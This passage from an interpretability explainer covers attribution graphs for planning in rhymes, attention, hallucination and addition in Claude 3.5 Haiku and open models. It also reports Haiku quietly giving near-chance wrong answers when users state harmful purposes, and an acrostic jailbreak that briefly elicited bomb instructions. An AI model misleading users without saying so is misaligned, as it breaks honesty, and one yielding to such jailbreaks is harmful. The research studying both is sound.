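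Lindsey and colleagues tested this in the original model by suppressing and injecting features at the newline, which strongly changed the probabilities of the final word. They also tried suppressing the "rabbit" and "habit" features and injecting a "green" feature from a different poem at one token after another. The final word changed only when they did this at the newline.

The planned word could determine the end of the line without affecting the middle, so the researchers built a second graph for the word "like". In this graph, the same "rabbit" features promote features for comparisons. When the researchers suppressed "rabbit", Haiku wrote "His hunger was a powerful habit". The intervention changed both the last word and the words leading up to it, replacing "starving", which hardly describes a habit, with "powerful".

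In a random sample of 25 poems, the researchers injected the "rabbit" or "green" feature at the newline, and Haiku ended its line on the injected word in 70 percent of cases. For example, after a first line ending in "light", it wrote "Upon the meadow's verdant green". The line no longer rhymes, but it leads naturally to its last word. One of the published successes ends in "hare", so the "rabbit" feature seems to represent the animal and not just the word.

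Planned-word features appeared in only about half of the poems the team examined. The transcoder may have missed them in the other half, or Haiku may not always plan the rhyme in advance.

### Forward and backward planning

In *Latent Planning Emerges with Scale* (April 2026), Michael Hanna and Emmanuel Ameisen turn the idea into two conditions. A model plans if it has an internal representation of a future word or concept that

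- causes the model to produce that word or concept more than one token later (forward planning), and
- causes the model to write a context that suits it (backward planning).

In their example of forward planning alone, "The capital of Texas is Austin", a model may already represent "Austin" at the word "Texas", and removing that representation may stop it from naming Austin. But the word in between, "is", would be the same for any capital, so the model has not chosen it to prepare for "Austin".

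Both conditions are about causes, which rules out much of the earlier evidence. Several research groups had trained probes to predict a model's later words from its current activations, and called it planning when the probes succeeded. A model that always writes 0, 2, 4, 6 would pass such a test without planning. Hanna and Ameisen repeated one of these experiments, in which a model continues a story by introducing a new animal. For Llama-3 8B, a small neural-network probe on the prompt's last token predicted the animal fairly well, with an F1 score (an accuracy measure that balances misses against false alarms) of 0.6 to 0.7. They then replaced all the activations at that token with those from a prompt that had led to another animal. In every model they tried, the other animal appeared less than 10 percent of the time.

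In May 2026, Anthropic introduced natural language autoencoders, which convert an activation into readable text. It reported that, for Claude Opus 4.6 on the carrot couplet, this text mentions "rabbit" as the planned rhyme before the model writes it. This suggests that newer Claude models also represent the ending early, but, as with the earlier result, it doesn't show that they use that representation.

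### Choosing "an" because of "accountant"

In the simplest case of backward planning, a model chooses a small word that has to agree with a later one. Hanna and Ameisen built three tasks of this kind.

| Choice | What the prompt describes | Planned word | Word that has to agree |
|---|---|---|---|
| "a" or "an" | A person whose job is keeping financial records | accountant | an |
| "is" or "are" | How many of 5 dogs remain after 4 have gone | 1 | is |
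| "el" or "la" (Spanish) | A sea animal that has eight tentacles | pulpo (octopus) | el |

The tests used Qwen-3 models, an open family from Alibaba, with 0.6, 1.7, 4, 8 and 14 billion parameters. All of them did well on sentences that called for "a", the more common article. On sentences that called for "an", the two smallest always chose "a", the middle sizes did better, and only the 14B model was right more than 80 percent of the time. On the counting task, the 8B and 14B models always produced "is" where it was needed. Smaller models wrote sentences like "there are 1 dog", so they had worked out the number but had not used it to choose the verb. Models of every size did badly on the Spanish task and had few planning features for it.

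To explain the successes, Hanna and Ameisen built attribution graphs with per-layer transcoders. In the 14B model's graph for the accountant sentence, features for "accountant" are active at "is", the last word of the prompt. These features activate "say a/an" features, which raise the logit for "an".

Setting the planning features to zero made the correct article less likely on "an" sentences. Where a model had wrongly chosen "a", multiplying the planning features by five made "an" much more likely, while boosting random features did not help. Changing the planning features in either direction had little effect on "a" sentences, as expected if models use "a" by default and need a plan only to choose "an".

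A less interesting explanation is that the "accountant" features might raise the logit for "an" directly, because the two words often occur together. To test this, the researchers boosted the planning features again but froze all the others, so that only the direct effect remained. The boost then hurt as often as it helped, so most of the effect passes through later features, as the graph indicates. A model might also treat "an accountant" as one long word, but that explanation is less plausible for "is 1 dog".

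The 4B and 8B models have the beginnings of the same mechanism. They have many active planning features when they get "an" right and far fewer when they get it wrong. Hanna and Ameisen suspect that training gives models little reason to plan. During training a model always sees the correct preceding text, so it never has to continue from its own wrong article.

### Couplets in open models

Rhyme needs planning over a longer distance, and the Qwen-3 results mostly don't show it. Hanna and Ameisen had the models write a second line for each of 985 first lines. The 14B model produced an exact rhyme about 60 percent of the time, but its graphs mostly show a late lookup of the rhyme sound. Near the end of the second line, "near end of line" features activate and cause attention heads to attend to the end of the first line. The heads copy forward features for its sound, such as "rhymes with -ayed",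 and the model then picks a word.

The researchers suppressed the sound features at the end of the first line and injected those of another rhyme. The larger models switched to the new rhyme in about 40 percent of cases, so the features meet the condition for forward planning. The words in the middle of the second line also changed, and in the 8B and 14B models they changed more than random sampling would explain. But these changes did not make the new rhyme more likely. With the injection still on, a model was as likely to produce the new rhyme at the end of its original second line as at the end of the altered one.

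Nainani, Watts and colleagues (2025), in *Detecting and Characterizing Planning in Language Models*, had already given the carrot prompt to Gemma-2-2B, which answered "A tasty treat, a crunchy habit". They count a feature as planning if it promotes a particular later word and if suppressing it changes the next token and at least one word in between, and removes the later word from the output. No feature met these criteria for "habit". The features that promote "habit" had an effect only at the last step, so the model improvised its rhyme, unlike Haiku, which had planned.

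On 60 short programming tasks, the same procedure classed 13 solutions as planned and 11 as improvised, and the rest were unclear. In one planned case, the model had to sort a list of pairs by their second element, which has index 1 in Python. A feature promoting "1" was already active when the model wrote the comma that introduces the sorting rule. When the feature was suppressed, the model closed the bracket instead and the program failed. These classifications are less reliable than they look, because some of the features that passed promoted one later token and nine tokens unrelated to the task.

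Maar, Paperno and colleagues (2026), in *What's the plan?*, reach a different conclusion, that even models with 1 billion parameters plan their rhymes. They tested 23 open models without transcoders. For each pair of rhymes, such as "-ing" and "-ight", they averaged the activations at the end of first lines with each rhyme and took the difference:

steering vector = 1.5 × (average for "-ight" lines − average for "-ing" lines)

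They added this vector at a single token, usually the last word of the first line. In one example, the first line ends in "wing". Without the vector, Gemma-2 9B continued with "Soaring above where true joy will sing", but with the vector added, it wrote "Soaring above bathed in a golden light".

Maar and colleagues tested whether the middle of a line prepares for the rhyme. They deleted the couplet's first line and the last word of its second, then had the model complete the second line without steering. A model given only "Soaring above bathed in a golden" has no first line to rhyme with, so if it still writes "light", the earlier words in the line must have led it to that ending. All the models restored the original rhyme more often than chance. For lines written under steering, they restored the new rhyme about as often as they restored the original rhyme for ordinary lines.

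The studies disagree partly because their tests differed. Hanna and Ameisen left the first line in place, so their models could still look up the rhyme there even if the second line prepared for it poorly, and the test could miss a weak effect. Nainani and colleagues required a plan for one particular word, while Maar and colleagues counted any word with the right sound. In the test that found the most planning, the effect could also come from subject matter rather than rhyme. Many "-ight" words, such as "light", "night" and "bright", share a subject, so a vector averaged over lines that end in them may make the model write about light. A line about light will often end in an "-ight" word without any plan to rhyme.

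### Where models keep the rhyme

In Haiku, steering worked at the newline. Maar and colleagues could steer every model at the last word of the first line, but steering at the newline had a pronounced effect only in Gemma-2 9B and Gemma-3 27B. Steering at the last word is weak evidence of planning, because changing "fright" to "fear" in a model's activations will change the rhyme even if the model doesn't use that word again until the end of the second line.

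Ma and Rui (2026), in *Where's the Plan?*, compared what probes find at the newline with what models use there. They trained linear probes to predict the rhyming word, which came about eight tokens later. On ordinary text, probes looking eight tokens ahead did no better than guessing from word frequencies, but on couplets, probes at the newline did much better. The newline probes' advantage over probes at the next token grew with model size, from 11 percentage points in Gemma-3 1B to 38 in Gemma-3 27B.

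To test causation, Ma and Rui used pairs of prompts whose first lines end in words with similar meanings but different sounds, such as "fright" and "fear" or "grief" and "pain". They copied the activations at one token, in all layers, from one prompt's run into the other's, and counted how often the new line switched to the rhyme of the prompt the activations came from. The results below are for the largest model in each family and the second-largest Gemma-3.

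| Model | Other rhyme after copying the last word | Other rhyme after copying the newline |
|---|---|---|
| Qwen3-32B | 76% | 1% |
| Llama-3.1-70B | 75% | 2% |
| Gemma-3-12B | 90% | 0% |
| Gemma-3-27B | 85% | 67% |

Probes could therefore detect the rhyme at the newline in large models from all three families, but only Gemma-3-27B used it there. In that model, information about the rhyme moves from the last word to the newline around layer 30 of 62, and five attention heads carry out most of this transfer. Changing only what these heads carry from the last word to the newline redirected the rhyme in 57 percent of lines, compared with 63 percent when the whole activation vector was replaced at the best single layer. These estimates are rough because they rest on five pairs of prompts, but the gap between Gemma-3-27B and the other models is far too large to be sampling error.

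Size alone doesn't explain this, since the 70B Llama model does not use the newline. The result also doesn't show that Gemma-3-27B chooses its last word early, as Haiku appears to, because the experiment tracked the sound of the rhyme. A model could copy that sound to the newline and still not choose a word until the end of the line.

### Separating a plan from an association

Even if everything in the Haiku graph is correct, it might not show a plan. Carrots are associated with rabbits and "grab it" rhymes with "rabbit", so features for "rabbit" might become active at the newline simply because the word is a likely ending. This association might make "rabbit" more likely throughout the line without affecting the words before it.

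Jacopin (2026), in *Planning or Improvisation?*, shows what happens when an injection merely makes a word more likely. He tried to reproduce the newline result in four open models with 0.6 to 2.6 billion parameters. In Gemma 2 2B, injecting "around" at the newline made it the first word of the next line in 703 of 720 samples, and the rhyme at the end did not change. A typical result was "Around the beach he soon found out". In Haiku, by contrast, the injected word usually came at the end of a line that led up to it. If the "rabbit" and "green" features merely made their words more likely, Haiku should have tended to write them as soon as they fitted.

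However, Jacopin's features may differ in kind from those of Lindsey and colleagues, because he searched for features that directly promote a word, whereas they traced back from a finished rhyme. He therefore ran another test on Gemma 2 2B that needed no features. He replaced all the activations at the newline with those from a poem that was identical except for the word to be rhymed. The other poem's rhyme appeared in 11 of 1,260 lines, compared with 4 without the replacement, a difference that could be due to chance. Jacopin treats this as a limit on how far the Haiku finding extends, not as a refutation of it.

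His work does weaken one part of the original argument. When he injected random directions into his models, their effects also concentrated at a single token, the last one before the output. An intervention that works at only one position is therefore not evidence of planning by itself. The newline result in Haiku is stronger evidence because the newline comes several words before the rhyme. But Lindsey and colleagues did not report steering strengths, so other researchers cannot judge how far they pushed the model from its normal state.

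The best evidence for a plan is that the words between the newline and the rhyme make the new ending more likely than the old line would have. The Qwen-3 couplets show that a change in those words is not enough. The deletion test of Maar and colleagues measures this effect most directly, and Ma and Rui's word pairs could remove its main weakness, which is that a shared subject might explain the result. Steering a line from "fright" to "fear" changes the sound while leaving the subject nearly the same. If a model given only the altered second line, with no steering, still ended it with a word that rhymes with "fear", a shared subject could not easily explain the rhyme.

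## Multiple-choice answers and unknown names: what a basic graph leaves out

Claude 3.5 Haiku answers "B" to the question "In what year did World War II end?" when the options are (A) 1776, (B) 1945 and (C) 1865. In the attribution graph that Ameisen and colleagues built for this answer, the main paths run from the "B" in the list of options to the "B" in the reply. The graph shows where the letter came from but not why the model selected 1945 over the other years, and a graph for the wrong answer "C" could have had the same shape.

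The step is missing because the graph freezes attention patterns, so it can't show why the model attended to option B. Graphs also omit inactive features, although an answer can depend on a feature being inactive. This second gap matters when Haiku either answers a question about a person or declines for lack of information.

### Queries, keys and values

Chris Olah describes the two parts of an attention head in the July 2025 edition of Anthropic's *Circuits Updates*. The query–key part determines where the head attends, and the output–value part determines what information it reads there and writes to the current position.

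In the query–key part, the head multiplies the residual stream at the current position, x_q, by a matrix W_Q to get a query. It multiplies the stream at each available position, x_k, by a matrix W_K to get a key. The dot product of a query and a key is the attention score:

score(q, k) = (W_Q x_q) · (W_K x_k) = x_qᵀ W_QK x_k, where W_QK = W_Qᵀ W_K

A function called softmax then converts the scores into shares that add up to 1, by raising e to the power of each score and dividing by the total. Suppose a head had only the three options to choose from, with scores of 1 for A, 3.5 for B and 1 for C. The shares would be 7, 86 and 7 percent. These shares are the attention pattern, and the output–value part uses them as weights:

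output at q = Σ over positions k of attention(q, k) · W_OV x_k

When researchers freeze attention, they treat the 86 percent as a constant. The graph can then show how much information about "B" reached the last position, because that amount is this constant multiplied by whatever was in the stream at option B. It can't show which features made the share 86 percent rather than 7.

A word that matters mainly through attention can therefore seem irrelevant. Ameisen and colleagues gave their 18-layer model a prompt that introduces the "National Digital Analytics Group" and then starts its acronym with "(N". The model added "DAG", but the word "National" had almost no influence in the graph. The researchers suspect that it mainly affected where the model attended.

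### Aunt Sally

A simpler failure involves the prompt "I always loved visiting Aunt Sally. Whenever I was feeling sad, Aunt", which Haiku completes with "Sally". The graph contains strong edges from "Sally" in the prompt to "Sally" in the output, so it explains only that the model wrote the name because it had appeared earlier.

Researchers already knew about induction, a mechanism for continuing repeated text. In its textbook form, one head copies information about each token to the next position, so the stream over "Sally" also records that the previous token was "Aunt". When "Aunt" appears again, a second head, the induction head, attends to the position after the earlier "Aunt" and copies "Sally" from it. The important step, matching the two occurrences of "Aunt", happens in the query–key part. Older methods could find this match in small models, so Ameisen and colleagues acknowledge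 that their graphs could count as a step backwards here.

### Attributing a score to pairs of features

Kamath, Ameisen and colleagues (2025), in *Tracing Attention Computation Through Feature Interactions*, addressed the problem four months after the original graphs. They use sparse autoencoders to write the stream at each position as a sum of features, a constant bias b and an error e:

x_q = Σ_i a_i v_i + b + e_q and x_k = Σ_j a_j v_j + b + e_k

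Here a is a feature's activation and v is its direction. Substituting both sums into the score and multiplying out gives

score(q, k) = Σ_i Σ_j a_i · a_j · (v_iᵀ W_QK v_j) + terms involving a bias or an error

Each term in the double sum pairs one query feature with one key feature. A positive term raises attention to the key's position, and a negative term lowers it. This decomposition is called query–key attribution, and its terms add up exactly to the attention score.

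This example uses invented numbers for the question about the war. The feature "need a multiple-choice answer" has an activation of 2 at the last position, "correct answer" has an activation of 1 on option B, and the pair has a weight of 1 in W_QK.

| Query side | Key side | Option A | Option B | Option C |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| "Need a multiple-choice answer" | "Correct answer" | 0 | 2 | 0 |
| Bias | "Correct answer" | 0 | 0.5 | 0 |
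| All other terms | All other terms | 1 | 1 | 1 |
| Score | | 1 | 3.5 | 1 |
| Share of attention | | 7% | 86% | 7% |

Kamath and colleagues found these two kinds of interaction in Haiku. The heads that carried "B" to the answer generally tended to attend to correct answers because of the bias, and this tendency was stronger when the context called for a multiple-choice answer. Removing the table's first row would reduce option B's share to 45 percent, which is still the largest.

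To test this, the researchers changed the "correct answer" features on the key side only, lowering them on the text of option B and raising them on A or C. The model's answer shifted with the features. The researchers could only partly explain how Haiku recognized the correct answer. The "correct answer" features drew on features for 1945 as the year the war ended and on features for the question's mention of the war's end, but error nodes hid the rest.

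In the Aunt Sally example, the attributions showed a looser match than in textbook induction. The heads that carried "Sally" forward attended to names, especially names of aunts and uncles. When the researchers removed the "name of aunt or uncle" features from the keys of these heads, Haiku stopped repeating "Sally" and predicted common names for aunts instead. They had to change between 3 and 10 percent of the model's heads. When they froze the attention patterns of all the other heads, changing fewer than half as many was enough, which suggests that other heads normally compensate.

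### Which heads carry an edge

Explaining a head's attention is useful only if the head contributed to the answer. Kamath and colleagues therefore also calculate how much of each edge in the graph passes through each head. For a source feature s and a target feature t, the contribution of head h, called its head loading, is

a_s · a_t · (v_tᵀ W_OV(h) v_s) · attention_h(s, t)

The last factor is the share of attention that the head gives to the source's position from the target's. This calculation is impractical for a graph built with transcoders, because its edges can span many layers and pass through chains of heads. In a model with 10 heads per layer, information crossing five attention layers can pass through any one head or none at each layer, giving 11⁵ (about 161,000) possible routes. Kamath and colleagues avoid this by using features of the residual stream at every layer, so that no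 edge crosses more than one attention layer. But the edges then pass through the original MLPs, which are nonlinear, so the edges may describe the model's behaviour only very close to the prompt studied.

Head loadings were essential to understanding how Haiku answers when asked whether a banana is yellow. It says "Yes", or "No" if the prompt says red instead. The two graphs had similar features on the word "banana", which gave no clear reason for the opposite answers, but the edges passed through different heads. One group of heads attended from the colour to "banana" when the two matched, and another did so when they clashed. Raising a "red" feature and lowering a "yellow" one in the queries of these heads was enough to change "Yes" to "No". The researchers had expected Haiku to recall the banana's colour first and then compare it with the colour in the prompt, but they found no clear evidence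 of this.

### The cost and limits of query–key attribution

The number of terms grows with the square of the number of features. With 100 active features at each of two positions, plus a bias and an error, one head's score for that pair of positions has 102 × 102 = 10,404 terms. Researchers sort the terms by size and read the largest.

Calculating how attention contributes to every edge is also slow. Draye, Lei and colleagues (2025) report in *Intrinsically Interpretable Attention via Sparse Post-Training* that it took several hours per graph even in GPT-2. They reduced this to minutes by retraining the model to use as few attention connections as possible. Only 0.22 percent of the connections remained active, and the model predicted text almost as well as before. On the prompt "The opposite of 'large' is", five heads accounted for 80 percent of the attention-related attribution, compared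 with more than forty in the original model. But the graph explains the retrained model, and the original may reach the same answer differently.

The method explains scores one position at a time, but softmax makes each position's share of the attention depend on the scores of all the others. Option B can receive most of the attention because its own score is high or because something lowered the scores of A and C. The attributions for the other positions contain the information needed to tell these cases apart, but researchers have to look for it by hand. *HeadVis* (Luger, Kamath and colleagues, 2026) still lists this as an open problem. Many models also adjust queries and keys according to their positions in the text, and the features do not capture this adjustment. If a story mentioned several aunts, for example, the attributions for Aunt Sally would not explain why the model chose the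 most recent one.

The label researchers give a head can also be too narrow. Luger and colleagues examined one of the heads that select multiple-choice answers and found no multiple-choice questions among the texts that activated it most. The head also worked on sentiment classification and on dialogue between two speakers. Their best guess is that it finds and copies whatever earlier content the model has marked as relevant, but they do not yet have a description precise enough to test.

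Other groups are looking for better units than whole heads or single pairs of features. Lee, Belinkov and colleagues (2026), in *Decomposing Query-Key Feature Interactions Using Contrastive Covariances*, split the space of queries and keys into a few interpretable parts and attribute attention scores to them. *Towards Understanding the Nature of Attention with Low-Rank Sparse Decomposition* (2025) replaces attention layers with sparsely active units and recovers the induction mechanism in a two-layer model. The Qwen3-1.7B graphs with attention nodes use units of this type. Selecting one of these nodes shows the pairs of query and key features that contributed most to its attention, as Neuronpedia's *Circuit Tracing with Interpretable Attention* explains.

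### Wrong answers for users with a harmful purpose

Query–key attribution has since helped to explain a safety-related behaviour. If the user first states a harmful purpose, Haiku often gives a wrong answer to a multiple-choice question, with no refusal or sign that it is holding anything back. In the November edition of Anthropic's *Circuits Updates* (2025), Purvi Goel and colleagues studied this using 129 two-option questions, each paired with a matching statement of harmful intent.

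| Condition | Correct answers |
|---|---|
| No harmful purpose | 100% |
| Harmful purpose stated | 48.1% |
| Harmful purpose, one refusal feature suppressed | 93% |
| Harmful purpose, "harm detection" feature raised on the wrong option | 81% |

With two options, 48.1 percent is about what guessing would give. A model that deliberately chose the wrong option every time would score close to zero.

One possible explanation was that the harmful context changed which answer the model took to be true. The researchers tested this by adding up the activation of the "correct answer" feature over the text of each option. When the user stated a harmful purpose, the total for the correct option fell, but it was still higher than the total for the wrong one on 93 percent of the questions. Haiku therefore still represented the right answer as correct in most cases.

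The heads that usually select the right answer often attended more to the wrong option, so the problem arose in attention. If these heads had still selected the right answer and a later component, such as the final MLP layer, had reversed it, they should have kept attending more to the correct option.

Goel and colleagues then looked for what was interfering with these heads. The usual pairing of "need a multiple-choice answer" with "correct answer" was still raising attention to the right option, but a second pairing was lowering the attention score. It combined a query-side feature that they call "refuse and redirect" with key-side features for harmful content. In other texts, "refuse and redirect" is active when the model detects a harmful request and offers an alternative. The interaction between these query-side and key-side features was 3.4 standard deviations below the average for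 1,000 random pairs of features. The "refuse and redirect" feature had almost no interaction with "correct answer".

The two effects left the options with similar scores, and the wrong one often scored slightly higher. This fits the near-chance accuracy without requiring the model to plan to mislead the user. Suppressing the "refuse and redirect" feature restored accuracy to 93 percent. Suppressing it only in the queries of some middle-layer heads had the same effect. This is the best evidence that the feature acts through attention, because the intervention leaves its other effects in place.

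The key side of the explanation is less certain. If harmful content on the correct option lowers its score, suppressing the "harm detection" feature there should also restore the right answer, but it did not do so consistently. Raising the feature on the wrong option did help, but only when the researchers changed more layers, starting earlier in the model. The model may spread its assessment of harm over many features, so that removing one is not enough. Error terms also interacted with "refuse and redirect" in ways the researchers could not explain.

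Haiku's base model, the version before it was trained to act as an assistant, answered all 129 questions correctly, so the behaviour appeared in later training. Goel and colleagues don't know whether that training created the mechanism or repurposed an existing one. Anthropic asks readers to treat these results like preliminary experiments a colleague presents at a lab meeting. The results come from one model and one artificial format, although the team saw signs of a similar interaction when users described medical symptoms or asked for help with a fake invoice.

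### Michael Jordan and Michael Batkin

Inactive features create a different problem. The Anthropic team behind the Dallas graph encountered it when studying hallucination, the tendency of language models to make up facts. In separate prompts, they asked Haiku which sport Michael Jordan plays and which sport Michael Batkin plays. Batkin is an invented name. Haiku answered "Basketball" for Jordan and apologized that it could not find a sports figure called Batkin.

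In the graph for Batkin, features related to sport push the model to name a sport, but a group of "can't answer" features outweighs them and leads to the apology. Features that are active in almost any conversation between a user and the assistant activate this group, so it seems to be on by default. Features for unfamiliar names strengthen the group further.

On the Jordan prompt, the "can't answer" features are inactive or much weaker. The researchers traced their inputs anyway and found that features for known people and known answers were inhibiting them. The invented numbers below show how this works for a "can't answer" feature with a threshold of 1.

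| Input to "can't answer" | Batkin | Jordan |
|---|---|---|
| Conversation with a user | 4 | 4 |
| "Unknown name" | 2 | 0 |
| "Known name" | 0 | −5 |
| Total | 6 | −1 |
| Activation | 6 | 0 |

An ordinary graph of the Jordan answer would include only active features, such as those for Jordan and basketball. It would show why the model chose basketball over other sports, but not why it answered at all. In the table, whether the model answers depends on the −5, but the edge with that value leads to an inactive feature, which the graph leaves out.

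The interventions mostly supported this account. When the researchers activated the "known answer" features on the Batkin prompt, Haiku output an apparently random sport, in one case chess. When they inhibited these features on the Jordan prompt, it sometimes output words such as "Hypothetical". However, activating the "unknown name" features was not enough to make Haiku decline to answer about Jordan. As in the Dallas tests, the interventions had to be far stronger than the features' normal activations, so the circuit is probably only part of the mechanism.

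### A familiar name without the facts

This circuit suggests one way hallucinations can arise. A familiar name may switch off the "can't answer" features even when the model lacks the fact it needs. The team tested this by asking Haiku to name a paper by Andrej Karpathy, a well-known AI researcher. Haiku named a famous paper on image recognition that he did not write. Some of the "known answer" features from the Jordan prompt were weakly active, and when the team inhibited them strongly enough, Haiku declined to answer. When asked for a paper by Josh Batson, a less famous researcher, Haiku said that it could not confidently name one. When the team activated the same features, Haiku made one up.

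These are single examples, but other models provide related evidence. *Do I Know This Entity?* (2024) had already reported directions that distinguish known from unknown athletes, films and other entities. Steering along these directions made a chat model refuse questions about known entities or invent details about unknown ones. The directions came from the base model, which suggests that chat training reused an existing ability to recognize names. Steering also disrupted later attention heads that normally carry facts about an entity to the end of the prompt, so the two gaps in a basic graph may be connected in that model.

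Declining to answer may not be the default in every model. Kazei (2026), in *Geometry of Confabulation and Refusal in Small Language Models*, gave 784 factual questions to Qwen3-1.7B, which answered 235 correctly, declined 147 and got 402 wrong. It declined only questions about events after its training data ended. On obscure facts from before that date, it was wrong about two-thirds of the time. Kazei found no single feature for these made-up answers, and suggests that they come from the model's ordinary way of answering when a fact is missing. Answering seems to be the default in this small model, and a cue such as a recent date has to switch it off.

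Kazei's steering results also show that an apology at the start of a reply is weak evidence that a model has declined. Pushing Qwen3-1.7B along a refusal direction made most of its wrong answers begin like refusals, but only about a third were refusals once complete. Forcing the model to start with the same words, without changing its activations, had the same success rate. The direction seems to control how the reply opens more than whether the model answers. The Anthropic graphs for declined questions also explain only the first token of the apology.

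### Why inactive features need paired prompts

Researchers can add an inactive feature to a graph if they already suspect it matters. Choosing one is hard, because millions of features are inactive on any prompt and almost all are irrelevant to the answer. Adding them all would make the graph unreadable.

A second prompt narrows the search. The questions about Jordan and Batkin are nearly identical but lead to opposite behaviour, so a feature that is active for Batkin and inactive for Jordan is a good candidate for one that recognizing the name suppressed. Ameisen and colleagues expect many future studies to depend on such pairs of prompts. The approach gives up some of the advantage of attribution graphs, because researchers have to guess which difference matters before writing the second prompt. They will also still miss any feature that is inactive on both prompts. As an alternative for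 future work, Ameisen and colleagues suggest ablating active features one at a time and recording which inactive ones switch on.

The Anthropic team needed a comparison of this kind to study a jailbreak, a prompt designed to get around a model's safeguards. The prompt asked Haiku to join the first letters of "Babies Outlive Mustard Block" and explain how to make the result. Haiku wrote "BOMB", began giving instructions, and refused only at the start of its next sentence. The graphs for the first few words had no strong paths towards a refusal, so they could not explain why it came late. Comparing them with the graph for a direct request suggested what was missing. Features for making a bomb were active on the direct request, but not on the word "BOMB" in the jailbreak, apparently because the model had not yet connected that word with the request for instructions. When the researchers activated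 one of these features there, at ten times the strength it reached later in the reply, Haiku could refuse immediately. This worked only if they let the attention patterns change, so adding the missing feature to a graph with frozen attention would not have fully explained the refusal.

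## Two-digit addition: when a graph may describe a different computation

A graph is incomplete because it omits attention scores and inactive features. It can also be wrong, because it describes a substitute network whose steps may differ from the model's own. Two-digit addition is well suited to studying this problem because researchers can record what a feature does on all 10,000 sums from 0 + 0 to 99 + 99.

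### Two paths to 95

Claude 3.5 Haiku completes the prompt "calc: 36+59=" with "95". To find out how, Ameisen and colleagues built an attribution graph and drew a grid for each feature active on the equals sign, with the first number on one axis and the second on the other. They marked each pair of numbers that activates the feature. A diagonal stripe means the feature responds to a particular sum, and a regular lattice means it responds to particular last digits.

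In the graph, one path works out the last digit. Features for numbers ending in 6 and in 9 activate a feature for that pair of digits, which activates features for sums ending in 5. Another path works out the rough size, from "about 30" and "about 59" to a sum of "about 92". A third, parallel path has medium precision. The last digit and the rough size together determine the answer. For example, a sum that lies from 88 to 97 and ends in 5 must be 95.

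Ameisen and colleagues call features like the one for "6 and 9" lookup-table features, and a short argument shows why the model needs something like them. Before its threshold, a feature adds up its inputs, so its value f on a problem is one amount that depends on the first number plus another that depends on the second. It follows that

f(1, 4) + f(2, 3) = f(1, 3) + f(2, 4)

because both sides contain the same four amounts. A feature that passes its threshold on 1 + 4 and on 2 + 3 must therefore also pass it on 1 + 3 or on 2 + 4, whose sums are not 5. No feature can detect "the sum is 5" by reading the two numbers directly. It needs an intermediate layer of features that respond to specific combinations.

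The researchers tested the graph by reversing the sign of one group of features at a time. Reversing the "ends in 6" group weakened the last-digit path and left the size path mostly intact, and Haiku confidently answered 98. The leading 9 stayed the same, and the last digit became 8, as if the model had added 9 + 9. But reversing the "ends in 9" group gave 91 rather than the 92 that 6 + 6 would suggest, so the exact digits probably mean little. Reversing the rough-size features on the two numbers weakened the size path without affecting the last-digit path. The two paths are therefore separate, at least in broad outline.

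Labelling the features was harder than this account suggests. Ameisen and colleagues at first relied on ordinary texts and thought the "6 and 9" feature detected sums ending in 5. They discovered the mistake only from its grid. They expect worse errors in areas such as refusal, where nobody can draw a grid of every possible input.

### Numbers on a helix

Kantamneni and Tegmark (2025), in *Language Models Use Trigonometry to Do Addition*, first studied how a model represents a number and then how it adds two numbers. They studied three open models. GPT-J solves 80.5 percent of the 10,000 problems, Pythia-6.9B solves 77.2 percent and Llama 3.1 8B solves 98 percent.

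In the activations over a number, they found a direction along which larger numbers lie farther out, as well as several circles. On a circle with period 10, the numbers go around once for every ten, so 6, 16 and 36 share a point. A line combined with a circle makes a helix, the shape of a screw thread. The fitted version combines one line with four circles:

h(a) ≈ C · [a, cos(2πa/T), sin(2πa/T) for T = 2, 5, 10 and 100]

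Here h(a) is the residual stream over the number a, and the matrix C converts the nine numbers in brackets into a vector the same size as the stream. The periods 2, 5 and 10 stood out in the data. The researchers included 100 partly because its signal was also strong and partly because people write numbers in base 10.

Adding two numbers on a circle means adding their angles. Kantamneni and Tegmark therefore propose that the models add by rotation, a method called the Clock algorithm. For 36 + 59, it works as follows.

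| Period | Angle for 36 | Angle for 59 | Total | Meaning |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 2 | 0° | 180° | 180° | Odd |
| 5 | 72° | 288° | 360°, or 0° | Multiple of 5 |
| 10 | 216° | 324° | 540°, or 180° | Ends in 5 |
| 100 | 129.6° | 212.4° | 342° | 95 |

The last row would be enough if a model could read angles exactly. But 95 and 96 are only 3.6 degrees apart on that row's circle, so a little noise could make the model confuse them. They are 36 degrees apart on the circle with period 10.

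A curve can fit activations well without the model using it, so Kantamneni and Tegmark tested the helix with activation patching. They ran GPT-J on a problem with a different first number, replaced the activations over that number with those for the right number or an approximation of them, and measured how much the logit for the right answer rose. At the best layer, patching in the full vector raised it by 8.34. The helix fit, which reduces the vector to nine numbers, raised it by 7.21. A fit using the nine directions along which the activations vary most raised it by 6.13, and a polynomial fit by 3.09. A helix fitted to the numbers in shuffled order had no such effect, so the formula's flexibility does not explain the result.

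The team then followed the helices through GPT-J. Attention heads, mostly in layers 9 to 14, copy them to the last position. MLPs 14 to 18 build a helix for the sum, and MLPs 19 to 27 turn it into logits. The central step is still unexplained. Adding angles requires something like the identity

cos(α + β) = cos α · cos β − sin α · sin β

which multiplies a quantity from one number by a quantity from the other. Kantamneni and Tegmark suspect that the MLPs use such identities, but they could not isolate the calculation.

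### How far the two accounts agree

In both accounts, the model works out the last digit and the size separately, then combines them. Ameisen and colleagues regard their features as essentially high- and low-precision versions of the Clock method. Some of the grids also resemble the patterns that Kantamneni and Tegmark found in neurons.

The lookup-table features could supply the missing step. A feature for "6 and 9" responds to a pair of points on the circle with period 10 and could write the point for 5, where the rotation should end. A model with enough such features could rotate the circle without multiplying anything. Testing this would require running both analyses on the same model. So far, one has been run on Haiku and an 18-layer research model, and the other on three older open models.

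Some differences remain. Haiku's graph contains features for answers that start with 9 or with 95, which no combination of circles describes well. Another feature promotes "simple" numbers, such as small numbers, 360 and multiples of 100. These features may belong to the part of the activations that a nine-number fit misses. The Clock account is also weaker for Llama 3.1 8B than for the other two models, and Kantamneni and Tegmark acknowledge that it may be one of several methods.

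The helix also shows how a transcoder could break up geometric structure. Suppose a feature takes the dot product of a number's position on the period-10 circle with the direction of 6. The result is 1 for numbers ending in 6, 0.81 for those ending in 5 or 7, and lower for the rest, so with a threshold of 0.9 the feature is active only for numbers ending in 6. Ten such features would cover the circle, each with a sensible label. But the graph would then show a table of digits where the model has a circle, and would not record that 6 lies next to 7 or that adding 1 is a small rotation. Ameisen and colleagues acknowledge a milder version of this problem. They say that some of their less important features that repeat at roughly regular intervals may be artifacts of a periodic representation, and that their features may not divide up the computation in the simplest way.

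### A transcoder that skips a step

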